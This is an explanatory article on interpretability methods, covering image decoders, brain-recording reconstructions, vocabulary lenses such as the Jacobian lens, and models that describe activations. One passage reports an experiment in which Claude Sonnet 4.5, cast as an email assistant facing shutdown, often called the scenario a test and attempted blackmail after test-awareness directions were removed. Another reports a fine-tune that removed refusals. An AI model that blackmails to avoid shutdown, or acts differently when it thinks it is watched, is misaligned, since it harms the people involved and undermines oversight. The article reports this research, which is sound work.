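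One way the rule can fail is that RCDM ignores something the vector encodes. The samples would then vary in it, and the vector would look more invariant than it is. To check for this, Bordes and colleagues ran the generated pictures back through the studied model and ranked 50,000 real photographs by how close their activations were to each picture's. The original photograph had an average rank of 1.00 for a backbone trained with the DINO method and 1.01 for one trained with SwAV. This rules out large omissions, but a sample could miss fine detail and still be closer to its original than to any other photograph.

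The check matters because some generators produce too much variety by design. Bordes and colleagues contrast RCDM with an earlier generator, IC-GAN, whose training targets for one vector include up to 50 photographs with similar vectors. Its samples cover the range of these photographs, so they would vary even in details that the vector records exactly.

The opposite failure is harder to catch. For the encoder that detects only cows, in a world where 90% of cow pictures contain grass, a perfect sampler would put grass in 90% of its pictures for z = 1. Eight samples would all show grass with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, and the rule would then wrongly count grass as encoded. Running the samples back through the encoder would not reveal the error, because the encoder ignores the background. Starting from a photograph of a cow on a beach would reveal it, because the samples would not preserve the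 sand. The finding about greyscale is fairly safe for the same reason, since a generator that learned mostly from colour photographs would not keep producing grey ones unless something in the vector caused it to.

### Modelling the lost information separately

In 2020 Rombach and colleagues gave the missing information a variable of its own. As Bordes and colleagues describe it, they combined a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a shorter vector y and can rebuild the image from it, with an invertible network that relates y to the studied model's representation z. For any fixed z the invertible network can run in both directions,

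v = t(y | z) and y = t⁻¹(v | z),

and training makes v look like standard random noise that has nothing to do with z. Everything about y that z does not determine then has to be in v.

With single numbers the idea reduces to ordinary regression. Let y be the brightness of the background and z one entry of the representation, both scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8. Then

y = 0.8z + 0.6v, so v = (y − 0.8z) / 0.6.

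This v also has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with z. The representation accounts for 0.8² = 64% of the variance in brightness, and v accounts for the other 36%. We can draw new values of v with z fixed to vary what the layer has lost, or change z with v fixed to vary what it has kept. RCDM offers no equally direct way to vary what the layer has kept, because its starting noise has no defined role like that of v.

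To make z easier to manipulate, Esser and colleagues trained a second invertible network that rearranges a representation into separate factors. This second network needs labels, which Bordes and colleagues consider a drawback.

The division between z and v is statistical, so it depends on the training photographs. With the cow encoder, for example, a typical value of v still gives a cow on grass. The method also cannot show anything that the autoencoder loses when it compresses the image.

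### Reconstructing what a person saw

Researchers have tested frozen generators hardest on recordings from the human brain. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels, while a person looks at photographs. The recording takes the place of z. A regression maps it to the features that a generator takes as input, and the generator produces an image from them. Training data are scarce because scanner time is expensive, so it helps to use a generator that has already been trained on photographs.

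In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024), Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues re-examined two such methods, one by Takagi and Nishimoto and the other, Brain-Diffuser, by Ozcelik and VanRullen. Both start from a coarse image and refine it with a text-to-image diffusion model, guided by CLIP features that the regression predicts from the recording. Shirakawa and colleagues compared them with iCNN, an older method that predicts the activations of an image classifier and then searches a generator's input space for a picture that produces those activations.

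The two newer methods had performed well on the Natural Scenes Dataset, which has up to 30,000 recordings for each of eight people. Shirakawa and colleagues reproduced these good results, although Takagi and Nishimoto's method did slightly worse than in the original publication. They then tested the methods on Deeprecon, a smaller dataset whose test set contains photographs from categories absent from the training set, as well as simple artificial shapes. Both newer methods did much worse, producing realistic pictures even when the person had looked at a plain geometric shape. iCNN's reconstructions were faithful to the originals on both datasets, so poor recordings in Deeprecon are unlikely to explain the newer methods' worse results.

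The first dataset is much less varied than its size suggests. Shirakawa and colleagues plotted the CLIP features of its captions and found about 40 clusters, most of which could be described with a single word such as "giraffe" or "tennis". Training and test images fell into the same clusters, and many test images closely matched training images, even in layout.

They also ran Takagi and Nishimoto's method on recordings with no information about the pictures, which they made by shuffling each voxel's values independently across the test images. Following the original procedure, they generated five pictures per recording and kept the one most similar to the photograph the person had seen. The results still looked convincing. Brain-Diffuser's published results did not involve this kind of selection, so the finding counts mainly against Takagi and Nishimoto's method. But it shows that good reconstructions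 may prove little if they were chosen by comparing them with the original photographs.

Shirakawa and colleagues also ran a test without brain data, computing the generator's input features directly from the photograph, as if the regression had been perfect. The two newer methods still produced pictures with the right subject but the wrong appearance. More accurate decoding of brain activity could not fix this, because the loss occurs after that step. In Brain-Diffuser, the features behind the coarse first image preserved the photograph well, and the loss came from the CLIP features.

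### Why the regression falls back on familiar categories

The regression has a problem of its own, which Shirakawa and colleagues call output dimension collapse. They consider ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. For a new recording, its prediction is always a weighted sum of the target vectors in the training set,

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N,

where y₁ to y_N are the features of the N training images and the recording affects only the weights m. Suppose there are three features, all giraffe pictures have the features (1, 0, 0) and all aeroplane pictures have (0, 1, 0). Every weighted sum then has a 0 in third place. If skiing is (0, 0, 1), the regression cannot predict it from any recording, however clearly the brain represents skiing. The generator will receive some mixture of giraffe and aeroplane and may well draw a good giraffe.

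Real targets are not so perfectly clustered. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures, point out that the formula strictly limits predictions only when there are fewer training examples than features. With more examples, the weighted sums can in principle produce any prediction, but the penalty pulls predictions towards the directions in which the training targets vary most. If the targets form clusters, those directions separate one cluster from another.

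To test this, Shirakawa and colleagues divided the Natural Scenes Dataset into 40 clusters and removed a whole cluster from training before predicting its images. The predictions moved into other clusters, and the share nearest to the correct cluster was often 0%, below the 2.5% expected by chance. A control with an equally small training set that included the cluster did far better. In simulations, adding new clusters helped, but adding more examples from the same clusters did not. The number of clusters the regression needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions, which is demanding but far less than filling the whole space would require. The algebra also applies to the least-squares maps into CLIP, although ImageNet's 1,000 classes give those maps far more varied targets.

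Standard scores had hidden the problem. Most papers report pairwise identification, which asks whether a prediction is closer to the correct image than to one other test image. Suppose the test set has k equally common categories, and the method recognises the category but nothing else. It then does no better than a coin toss against images from the same category and wins with probability q against the rest, for an expected accuracy of

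0.5/k + (1 − 1/k)q.

With q = 1, this is 75% for two categories and 95% for ten. Even in the experiment that removed whole clusters, pairwise accuracy often stayed above 50%.

In a much harder test, the predicted CLIP features had to be closer to the correct test image than to any of the 8,859 training images. The success rate was nearly 0%. That alone would be weak evidence against the features, because many training images closely resemble the test images. But the classifier activations that iCNN predicts passed the same test moderately often at some layers, so the recordings contained details that the predicted CLIP features did not capture.

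### Narrowing the signal

Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *BrainBits*, measured how much of the recording these methods need. They passed the recording through a bottleneck, a linear map that reduces it to L numbers, and trained this map together with the map into the generator's features. Then they varied L and observed how picture quality changed.

Brain-Diffuser normally receives about 14,000 voxels, but with L = 50 it kept most of its quality by every measure. The table also gives two reference points that Mayo and colleagues recommend. They got the noise baseline by training and running the same method on random numbers instead of the recordings, and the ceiling by giving the generator the photograph's true features.

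| Measure of similarity to the photograph | Noise baseline | Ceiling | Share of full performance kept with 50 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim (trained to match human judgements) | 0.15 | 0.75 | 75% |
| CLIP similarity | 0.48 | 0.88 | 95% |
| SSIM (local structure) | 0.15 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Pixel correlation | 0.05 | 0.70 | 89% |

The baselines affect how we should read such percentages. Suppose the full method scored 0.80 on CLIP similarity and the narrowed one 0.76. The narrowed method would have 95% of the full score, but noise already scores 0.48, so it would have kept 0.28 of the 0.32 that the recording adds, or about 88%. On SSIM, noise and perfect features differ by just 0.15, so the recording can change the score only a little.

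Fifty numbers can also hold a substantial amount of information. Naming one of 40 clusters takes less than six bits, and a single number stored to ordinary precision takes 32. The bottleneck learns which mixtures of voxels are most useful, and neighbouring voxels probably carry much of the same information. The result therefore shows that these methods leave most of the recording unused, and that better pictures are not evidence that a method extracts more information from the brain, but it does not show that the generator invents nearly everything. Mayo and colleagues found that the 50 numbers effectively varied along about 16 directions, compared with 2,257 for the full recordings. Very small bottlenecks carried information about brightness, contrast and edges, while information about the main object kept increasing with L.

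They also tested a method by Tang and colleagues that turns recordings into text, where a fluent generator can produce similarly misleading results. In one story, the speaker describes a woman whose job is washing dogs. In the text generated from the full recording, she has a degree in psychology.

### Controls for a persuasive generator

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, express the problem as a likelihood ratio,

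Λ = P(convincing picture | it reflects the signal) / P(convincing picture | it does not).

A modern generator is likely to produce a realistic picture whether the method is genuine or spurious. In an illustration with assumed values, the probability is 0.95 for a genuine method and 0.90 for a spurious one, so their ratio, Λ, is about 1.06. Someone who gave the method an even chance of being genuine should move from 50% to only about 51% after seeing a realistic picture. If the test is instead to pick the right photograph out of 100, a genuine method might succeed 90% of the time and a spurious one 1% of the time. Λ is then 90, and the same person should move to about 99% if the method succeeds.

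Researchers seldom measure how often a convincing picture appears when the input lacks the target information. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend measuring this with a negative control, an input without that information, which goes through the entire procedure, including any selection of results. If a meaningless input gives a convincing picture 20% of the time, the best of five pictures will be convincing with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A control that generated only one picture would badly underestimate this probability.

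They also warn against scoring a picture with the same features that guided its generation. In a reanalysis of Koide-Majima and colleagues' imagery study, pictures made from decoded CLIP features alone won about 75% of pairwise comparisons in CLIP space, but their pixel correlation with the targets was close to chance. The reanalysis also found that the study had reported its best examples selectively. The reanalysis is still under review, and Kamitani and Shirakawa co-wrote it, so it provides less independent support than work from another group would. BrainBits comes from a separate group, and its noise baselines support a similar conclusion about generators.

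Zhang and colleagues propose a more specific control. They run the finished pipeline on the recording from a different trial and measure how far the score drops. The size of the drop depends on which trial they choose. In an invented example, a method scores 90% with the right recording, 50% with a recording for a different kind of scene, and 88% with a recording for a different picture from the same category. The 40-point drop shows that the method uses the brain recording, but the 2-point drop shows that it takes almost nothing from the recording beyond the category. Zhang and colleagues have not yet validated the measure on independent data, and they note that even a clear drop within a category would not prove that every visible detail is genuine.

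Some studies already use part of this idea. Human raters see the target and choose between the reconstruction from the right recording and one that the same method made from another recording, so both pictures benefit equally from the generator. Zhang and colleagues compiled such results for photographs that people saw and for ones that they only imagined. On seen images, the methods MIRAGE and MindEye2 scored 84% and 83%, where chance is 50%. On imagined images, where the brain signal is weaker, they scored 78% and 57%. The figures come from two separate reports, so they are not a controlled comparison, but they suggest that two methods that perform about equally well on a strong signal can differ greatly on a weak one.

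The same-category control is easy to run on an artificial network. One can test whether a layer records a beagle's pose by decoding the layer's activation for a second beagle in a different pose and checking whether the pose in the generated image changes. If it doesn't, either the layer does not record the pose or the map into the generator loses it. Feeding the generator the photograph's true features shows whether it can draw the pose at all.

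## Reading a language model's hidden state as vocabulary words

A language model's last step already turns vectors into words, so people can use it to read the model's activations without a second network. The result is a ranked list of words, which is less vivid than a generated picture but leaves less room for invented detail. However, this step is trained on vectors from the final layer, and the methods below differ in how they convert a middle-layer vector into that form.

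### The unembedding matrix and the logit lens

After the last layer, L, the model rescales the vector at each position to a standard size, an operation written norm. It then multiplies the result by a fixed matrix W_U, the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row is a direction, and a token's score measures how far the rescaled vector goes along its row, as with the "dog" direction in the first section. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token, which add up to 1:

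p = softmax( W_U norm(h_L) ).

The logit lens (logit is another name for a score before softmax) applies the same formula to the vector of an earlier layer ℓ:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U norm(h_ℓ) ).

The logit lens leaves out everything the later layers add to the residual stream, so it shows which words the model would produce if those layers did nothing. This is a good approximation near the output, but it gets worse in earlier layers because the remaining layers have much more to add. Those layers may also move a concept from one direction to another, in which case W_U returns the wrong word or nonsense.

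*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, shows this for Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight Google model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Completing it sensibly requires identifying the animal as a spider. In the earlier layers shown, the logit lens gave tentative continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

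### The tuned lens

The tuned lens inserts an affine map, fitted separately for each layer:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ) ).

The fitting adjusts the matrix A_ℓ and the constant vector b_ℓ so that the resulting probabilities match the model's final probabilities for the same text as closely as possible. It uses the output-matching loss from the section on fitted maps, which needs no labels. Because the tuned lens is fitted to match the model's output, it predicts that output well from every layer.

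That can be a disadvantage for interpretation. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. One prompt required the model to infer "Mars" as an intermediate step towards the answer "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards (layers are numbered from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth), while "Mars" appeared only lower in its rankings. Much as in the cow example, this happens because the loss rewards the tuned lens for predicting the usual final output, even if the model has not computed it yet.

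The problem was worse in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. A_ℓ changed almost nothing there, and nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from b_ℓ, which is the same for every input. The tuned lens's readings at those depths therefore mostly reflected a prior about text in general.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues replace the fitted map with one they calculate from the model. If we change the vector at layer ℓ and position t slightly, the final vectors at that position and at all later positions t′ change too. The Jacobian

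∂h_{L,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t}

records by how much. The Jacobian lens averages this matrix over source positions t, over the positions t′ from t onwards, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like the model's training data:

J_ℓ = average over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts of ∂h_{L,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t}.

To read an activation, one multiplies it by this matrix and then unembeds as usual:

Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ) ).

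When J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, this is the same as the logit lens. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues stopped the calculation one layer before the end because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier.

The Jacobian lens uses backpropagation, the backward sweep that computes gradients, to build a forward map from earlier layers to the final one. A later section uses backpropagation to trace outputs back to the input. Each sweep starts from one entry of the final vector and gives that entry's derivatives with respect to the vectors at every earlier layer and position. Filling in the matrices for a prompt takes one sweep per entry, which can mean thousands of sweeps, but each reading afterwards takes only one matrix multiplication and an unembedding. The averaging doesn't need much text. With only ten prompts, the Jacobian lens was already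 better than the other two lenses at finding intermediate steps.

A small example shows the difference from the logit lens. Suppose activations have two entries and the vocabulary has two words, "cat" with row (1, 0) and "dog" with row (0, 1). The later layers rotate every vector by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). For h = (1, 0), they do this by adding (−1, 1) to the residual stream. The final vector is (0, 1), so the model's top word is "dog".

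The logit lens applies the two rows to h directly. "Cat" scores 1 and "dog" scores 0, so it reads "cat". The Jacobian of a rotation is the rotation itself, whatever the input, so the average is

J = ( 0 −1 ; 1 0 ),

with a semicolon between the rows, and Jh = (0, 1). "Cat" now scores 0 and "dog" scores 1, so the Jacobian lens reads "dog". At this layer the direction for "dog" is (1, 0), which is exactly the direction that the logit lens takes for "cat". In general, each row of W_U J_ℓ is the layer's own direction for one token.

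The tuned lens could learn the rotation too, given varied enough inputs. But suppose activations have a third entry that is 1 whenever the model is about to output "dog", and that the later layers ignore. The tuned lens can still put weight on that entry, as Grant showed for stitching. The Jacobian lens gives it no weight, because changing the entry never changes the output, so its column in J is zero. The Jacobian lens also has no constant term, so it cannot give the same answer for every input, as the tuned lens does in early layers.

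### Why average over contexts

The Jacobian from a single prompt combines the effect an activation generally has on the model's output with effects specific to that prompt. Suppose a direction represents France, and we test it in ten prompts. In one, the model has to name a country's capital, and a step along the direction raises the score of "Paris" by 5 and leaves "France" unchanged. In each of the other nine, the step raises "France" by 1 and leaves "Paris" unchanged. From the first prompt alone, we would label the direction "Paris". Averaged over all ten, "France" gains 0.9 and "Paris" 0.5, so we would label it "France". Over a thousand unrelated prompts, uses as specific as naming the capital should affect the average even less.

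Averaging also reduces the saturation problem from the first section. In the example of the horned head and the patched hide, if half the photographs show both cues and half show neither, each cue's average gradient is 0.5 instead of zero. But if a direction makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely in the other half, the effects cancel and the lens misses the connection.

### How well the readings match known steps

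On the Gemma prompt, *J-Space* reports that the Jacobian lens shows "spiders" from layer 21, several layers before the logit lens shows the animal. That word is the top one at layers 22 to 24, and words for body parts such as "legs" and "claws" follow at layer 25.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this more widely with six kinds of prompt, each of which required a known intermediate concept that was neither in the text nor the next word. The Jacobian lens ranked these concepts higher than the other lenses did on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for some kinds, such as two-step factual questions, and substantial for others, such as planned rhymes and the order of operations in arithmetic. The tuned lens did worst, and recovered almost nothing on two kinds of prompt where the next token was only a full stop or a line break. The order was reversed for predicting the next token, with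 the Jacobian lens last. The comparison favors the Jacobian lens because every concept was a single token, but anyone looking for hidden steps needs to find this sort of concept. Gurnee and colleagues still call the logit lens very useful in practice, and found that it captures much of the same content in later layers.

On an arithmetic problem, the Jacobian lens and a second method that shares no directions with it located the steps of the calculation at the same depths. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens on the larger Claude Opus 4.5 ranked 21 first around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. The researchers also altered each value without the lens, by adding the difference between the average activations for two values. Altering the 21 changed the answer only around layer 71, altering the 42 only around layer 79, and altering the 49 only near the end.

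An experiment on directing a model's thoughts is harder to interpret. Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and "orange" became the top word in several layers. As a negative control of the kind Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend, the experiment included prompts that did not mention the target, and the target almost never appeared in those readouts. However, it appeared on most trials when the prompt mentioned it without an instruction to think about it. "Orange" is therefore good evidence that the activations carried the concept, but much weaker evidence that the model was following the instruction.

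### Swapping one word for another

A correct reading might still be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchange two concepts inside the activation. They take the lens directions for the original word and its replacement, put them side by side as the columns of a matrix V, and find by least squares the two coordinates c with which these directions best rebuild the activation h. Then they exchange the coordinates and write the result back:

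h_new = h + V(c_swapped − c).

If h has 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the new vector has 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". The part of h outside the plane of the two directions doesn't change.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" for "ant" in Sonnet 4.5's hidden state at every position changed its answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, with replacements drawn at random from the same category, the swap made the matching new answer rank first in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swaps of the answer. This suggests that later layers computed the answer from the new concept, though the "ant" direction might conceivably already contain some "6".

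The arithmetic problem gives clearer evidence. Replacing 42 with 63 in Sonnet 4.5 made 70 much more likely, and 63 + 7 is 70. Replacing 21 with 63 made 133 much more likely, and 63 × 2 + 7 is 133. If the swap only pushed 63 towards the output, both replacements would have produced 63.

The researchers also tested whether the lens directions matter more than other directions that carry the same concept. They made a vector for each concept from average activations, without the lens, and split it in two. One part was the best approximation by a positive mixture of a few lens directions (16 in one experiment, 25 in the other), and the other was the remainder. They had to limit the number of directions because there are more tokens than dimensions, so an unlimited mixture could rebuild almost any vector. The table shows how often a swap succeeded when Sonnet 4.5 had to name an item it had been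 told to think of, such as a sport, and when it had to answer a two-step question.

| What the experimenters swapped | Naming the item (new item among the top five outputs) | Two-step question (new answer first) |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions for the two words | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept vector made of lens directions | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

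The lens part accounted for 6–7% of the concept vector's variance in the naming task and roughly 10–15% in the two-step questions, but it produced most of the effect. The naming result follows partly from the method, because the lens picks out directions that make the model produce a word. The two-step result is more informative because the swapped word is not the answer.

The same swap can also change several kinds of answer. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers to prompts about France's capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. But over 192 trials with 16 kinds of question, only 76 swaps succeeded at ordinary strength and 101 at double strength. At ordinary strength, swaps of countries worked in 42 of 48 trials and swaps of number words in none of 48. In most failures, the original concept was weak along its lens direction before the swap. Either the model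 answers these number questions through a different mechanism, or it represents the numbers along directions that differ from those of the number tokens.

### Removing the words altogether

In the ablation experiments, Gurnee and colleagues removed the activation's components along the ten most active lens directions, without replacing them, at each position across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words that the unaltered model ranked among its ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would disrupt intermediate steps rather than the output itself.

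Altering the widest band of layers reduced accuracy on the two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. It hardly affected performance on judging sentiment, picking the odd one out, answering multiple-choice knowledge questions or finding answers in a given passage. Performance on translation, summarising, analogies and writing sonnets fell well below that of an unaltered Haiku 4.5. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

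Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts as something that does not depend on these directions. In the paper itself, though, performance fell below Haiku's level on some tasks, including TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, while performance on multiple-choice questions was fine. The difference may be whether the model has to produce the word or only recognise it.

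A more selective ablation removed only the directions for words that suggest an artificial situation, such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". Sonnet 4.5 was playing an email assistant that learns of an executive's affair and of his plan to shut it down. In unaltered runs, it said the scenario was a test 71% of the time and never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the ablation, it said so 3% of the time and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The reported rates compare altered runs with unaltered ones, so removing any similar set of directions might have caused some of the change.

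Gurnee and colleagues compare the lens directions to the "global workspace" that one theory uses to explain conscious access in the human brain. Anthropic says the findings do not show whether Claude is conscious.

### Evidence from other groups and open models

Some of the evidence comes from models other than Anthropic's. According to Gurnee and colleagues, Li and colleagues had already used the logit lens to find the intermediate entity in two-step questions and changed the answers by altering activations along the directions it found. The Gemma readings in *J-Space* support the claim that the Jacobian lens finds such concepts earlier, but they come from one prompt and involve no swaps.

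Anthropic also invited outside experts to respond to the paper. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects their responses. In it, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, independently replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model. Anthropic has also released code and the test prompts, so other groups can repeat the swaps on open models. The exact success rates above are specific to the Claude models.

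### Concepts that do not fit into one token

The lens has one direction per token, so it can only show concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, appears as two separate words that a reader has to combine. "Blackmail" appears as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". A list of words also doesn't show how they are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might belong to a correct answer or to a question about whether spiders have eight legs.

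Gurnee and colleagues tried to extend the vocabulary with a "template lens" that covers about 12,700 common words. For each word, a language model writes passages that end just before the word would appear. The word's direction is the average activation at those endings minus the average for the other words, corrected for directions in which activations generally vary a lot. On two-step questions whose hidden concept was one to four tokens long, the Jacobian lens did sharply worse on longer concepts, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. Swapping the "Tchaikovsky" direction for the "Beethoven" direction changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German, but swapping the directions for the names' first tokens did not. Like the tuned lens, the template lens is fitted to predict upcoming words and sometimes skips ahead to the answer. Methods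 that describe an activation in free text, the subject of the next section, can express whole phrases but carry a greater risk of confabulation.

### Slopes, early layers and content without words

The Jacobian describes the effect of small changes, but the lens multiplies the entire activation by it. Suppose a later layer computes max(0, x − 2), and x is 1 in half of all contexts and 3 in the other half. The slope is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second, so the average slope is 0.5. The lens then predicts 0.5 where the true output is 0, and 1.5 where it is 1. These predictions are in the right order despite being the wrong size, which is a reason to trust the lens's ranking of words more than their probabilities.

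In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise. The early layers may not contain anything ready to put into words, or the average Jacobian may be a poor summary of so many remaining layers. In an experiment that measured activations without the lens, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the input vector for a country's name with mixtures of two countries' vectors in varying proportions. In early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country's to the other's as the proportions changed. From about layer 38, where the readings start to make sense, it stayed close to one and then switched abruptly to the other. This change within the model makes the first explanation more plausible, but early layers may still hold concepts in a form the lens cannot read.

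Even in the middle layers, the lens doesn't capture most of an activation. About 25 lens directions are active at a time, and together they explain at most 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions would. Much of the rest seems to concern grammar and bookkeeping, which the model uses but rarely puts into words.

A word's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information. When Sonnet 4.5 continued passages with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right column, which requires some record of their length. But numbers rarely appeared in the readings, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the model answered a question about the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed one answer from 46 to 65.

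A word can also be on the list but play no part in the task. For passages in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared about equally often whatever the model had to do. When the model was asked to name the language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language it named. When it was asked for a famous author who wrote in the language, the swap changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when it only had to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish even after the swap.

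## Asking a language model what an activation contains

If people ask a language model to repeat or summarise a passage but put an activation where the passage would be, the model will often describe the activation. Its answer can be a full sentence, so it can express concepts that take more than one token to name, and the relations between them. In most of the experiments below, the reading model is a copy of the studied model, so its layers are compatible with the activation, but the two models have also learned the same facts.

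### Replacing a placeholder with an activation

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, do this without any training. They run the studied model on a text and save the activation v from one position and layer. Then they run the same model on a second prompt, made of a placeholder token and a request such as "Please repeat the previous message". At an early layer k they overwrite the placeholder's vector,

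h_k(placeholder) = v,

and let the later layers run normally. Later positions take in information from the placeholder through attention, the operation that moves information between token positions in a transformer. The model therefore continues roughly as if it had read a message with the content of v. For a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, Chen and colleagues used five placeholders in a row and k = 3.

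A language model can easily keep writing after it has used up what v contains. If it writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", v may hold only "Mount Everest", and the rest may follow from those two words. Chen and colleagues therefore give each word t_i the score

P(t_i | earlier words, v) − P(t_i | earlier words),

where the second probability comes from a run without the replacement. Suppose "Mount" has a probability of 0.6 with v and 0.001 without it, while "attraction", coming after "a popular tourist", has 0.85 and 0.84. "Mount" scores 0.599 and must come from the activation. "Attraction" scores 0.01, so it is no evidence that v contains anything about tourism, though v might.

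The method was tested on descriptions of text-adventure games. A language model was asked which of two states an object was in, given the activation at the object's last mention. Its answers were right 60% to 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, and activations from deeper layers gave better results. A linear probe needed about 100 labelled examples to do as well.

*Patchscopes* (2024) describes a family of such methods, including the logit lens. The experimenter chooses the prompt, position, model and layer that supply the activation and those that receive it, and may transform the activation in between. The receiving prompt can also be an unfinished sentence. For example, if the activation for a country is inserted at a placeholder after "The official currency of", the model should name that country's currency.

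Both methods have the weakness that the model's early layers were not trained to process such vectors. Those layers normally receive the starting vectors of tokens, whereas an activation from layer 15 also contains whatever fifteen layers have added. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026) attributes the methods' brittleness to this mismatch. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that vectors at the first layer point in very different directions from those at later layers, and that directions change much less from one layer to the next after that. Inserting the activation slightly later and training the reading model on such activations should therefore both help.

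### Training on questions and answers about activations

LatentQA takes the second route and fine-tunes a copy of the studied model (trains it further on a narrower task) to answer questions about inserted activations. The training requires activations with known descriptions, which don't exist, so Pan and colleagues make them by telling the studied model how to behave. For example, the studied model answers the prompt "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" with "It be blue, matey". The copy is asked how the assistant will speak, and the correct answer is "Like a pirate".

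If the reading model always received the activations for the whole prompt, it could learn to pick out the word "pirate" and ignore everything else. Pan and colleagues therefore often supply only the activations for the user's message, which still carry traces of the instruction because of attention. In an example from the first version of the paper (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024), the instruction asks for a sense of triumphant hubris and the user mentions setting ambitious goals. From the activations for the user's message alone, the reading model has to predict that the assistant would talk about past difficulties as if it had overcome them effortlessly.

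The dataset has 16,732 items: 8,703 about information supplied in the prompt, 4,670 about goals and 3,359 about personas. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the questions and answers. It also wrote some of the replies, because the studied model did not always follow its instructions. So the answers describe what an instruction calls for, and nobody has checked them against what the studied model's activation contains.

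In one test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a hidden instruction to play one of 25 famous people. LatentQA's trained reading model received only the activations for the user's messages. It identified everyone on an easy list and 92% of the people on a harder list of only scientists. GPT-4, which received the text of the conversation including the replies, scored 2.7 percentage points lower on the easy list and 18.7 points lower on the hard one. SelfIE, which doesn't train the reading model, scored more than 75 points lower than LatentQA on both lists, which shows how much the training matters.

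However, the studied model had read the instruction, though the reading model had not, so the "Claude Shannon" recovered from the activations may be a name from the studied model's prompt. Recovering it would be useful for auditing a system with a secret prompt, but it reveals little about what the model adds to its input.

A second test covered six kinds of facts, such as the currency of a country mentioned in a phrase. LatentQA was 38.2 points more accurate than Patchscopes and 32.2 points more than linear probes. Pan and colleagues argue that a reading model that made up its answers could not do so well. They also changed the studied model's weights to make the reading model give a chosen answer, for example that the assistant is a rogue chemist. The studied model had refused all 30 harmful requests in a test, but complied with all of them after the change. This is some evidence that the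 reading model's answers relate to what drives the studied model's behaviour, though fine-tuning often weakens refusals whatever its target.

### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train reading models on a broader mixture of tasks and test them on problems unlike any in the training data. Each prompt gives the layer number, one placeholder per activation and a question in ordinary language. After the second layer, they add the activation v to the placeholder's own vector h:

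h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

If h has length 10 and v has length 150, the formula shrinks v to length 10 before adding it. Activations from any layer are therefore added at a length the model normally processes, but any information in their original length is lost.

The training mixture contains about a million examples. Some come from the LatentQA dataset, and some are yes/no questions from seven classification tasks, such as whether a review is positive. The rest are context-prediction examples, in which the oracle receives the activations for 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and has to produce up to 20 tokens that came just before or after them. This task works with any text and needs no labels. In a comparison on Qwen3-8B with 400,000 examples per mixture, using 60% of the examples for context prediction improved most results. But reproducing the preceding text also directly trains the oracle to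 recover the studied model's input, which matters for the objection below.

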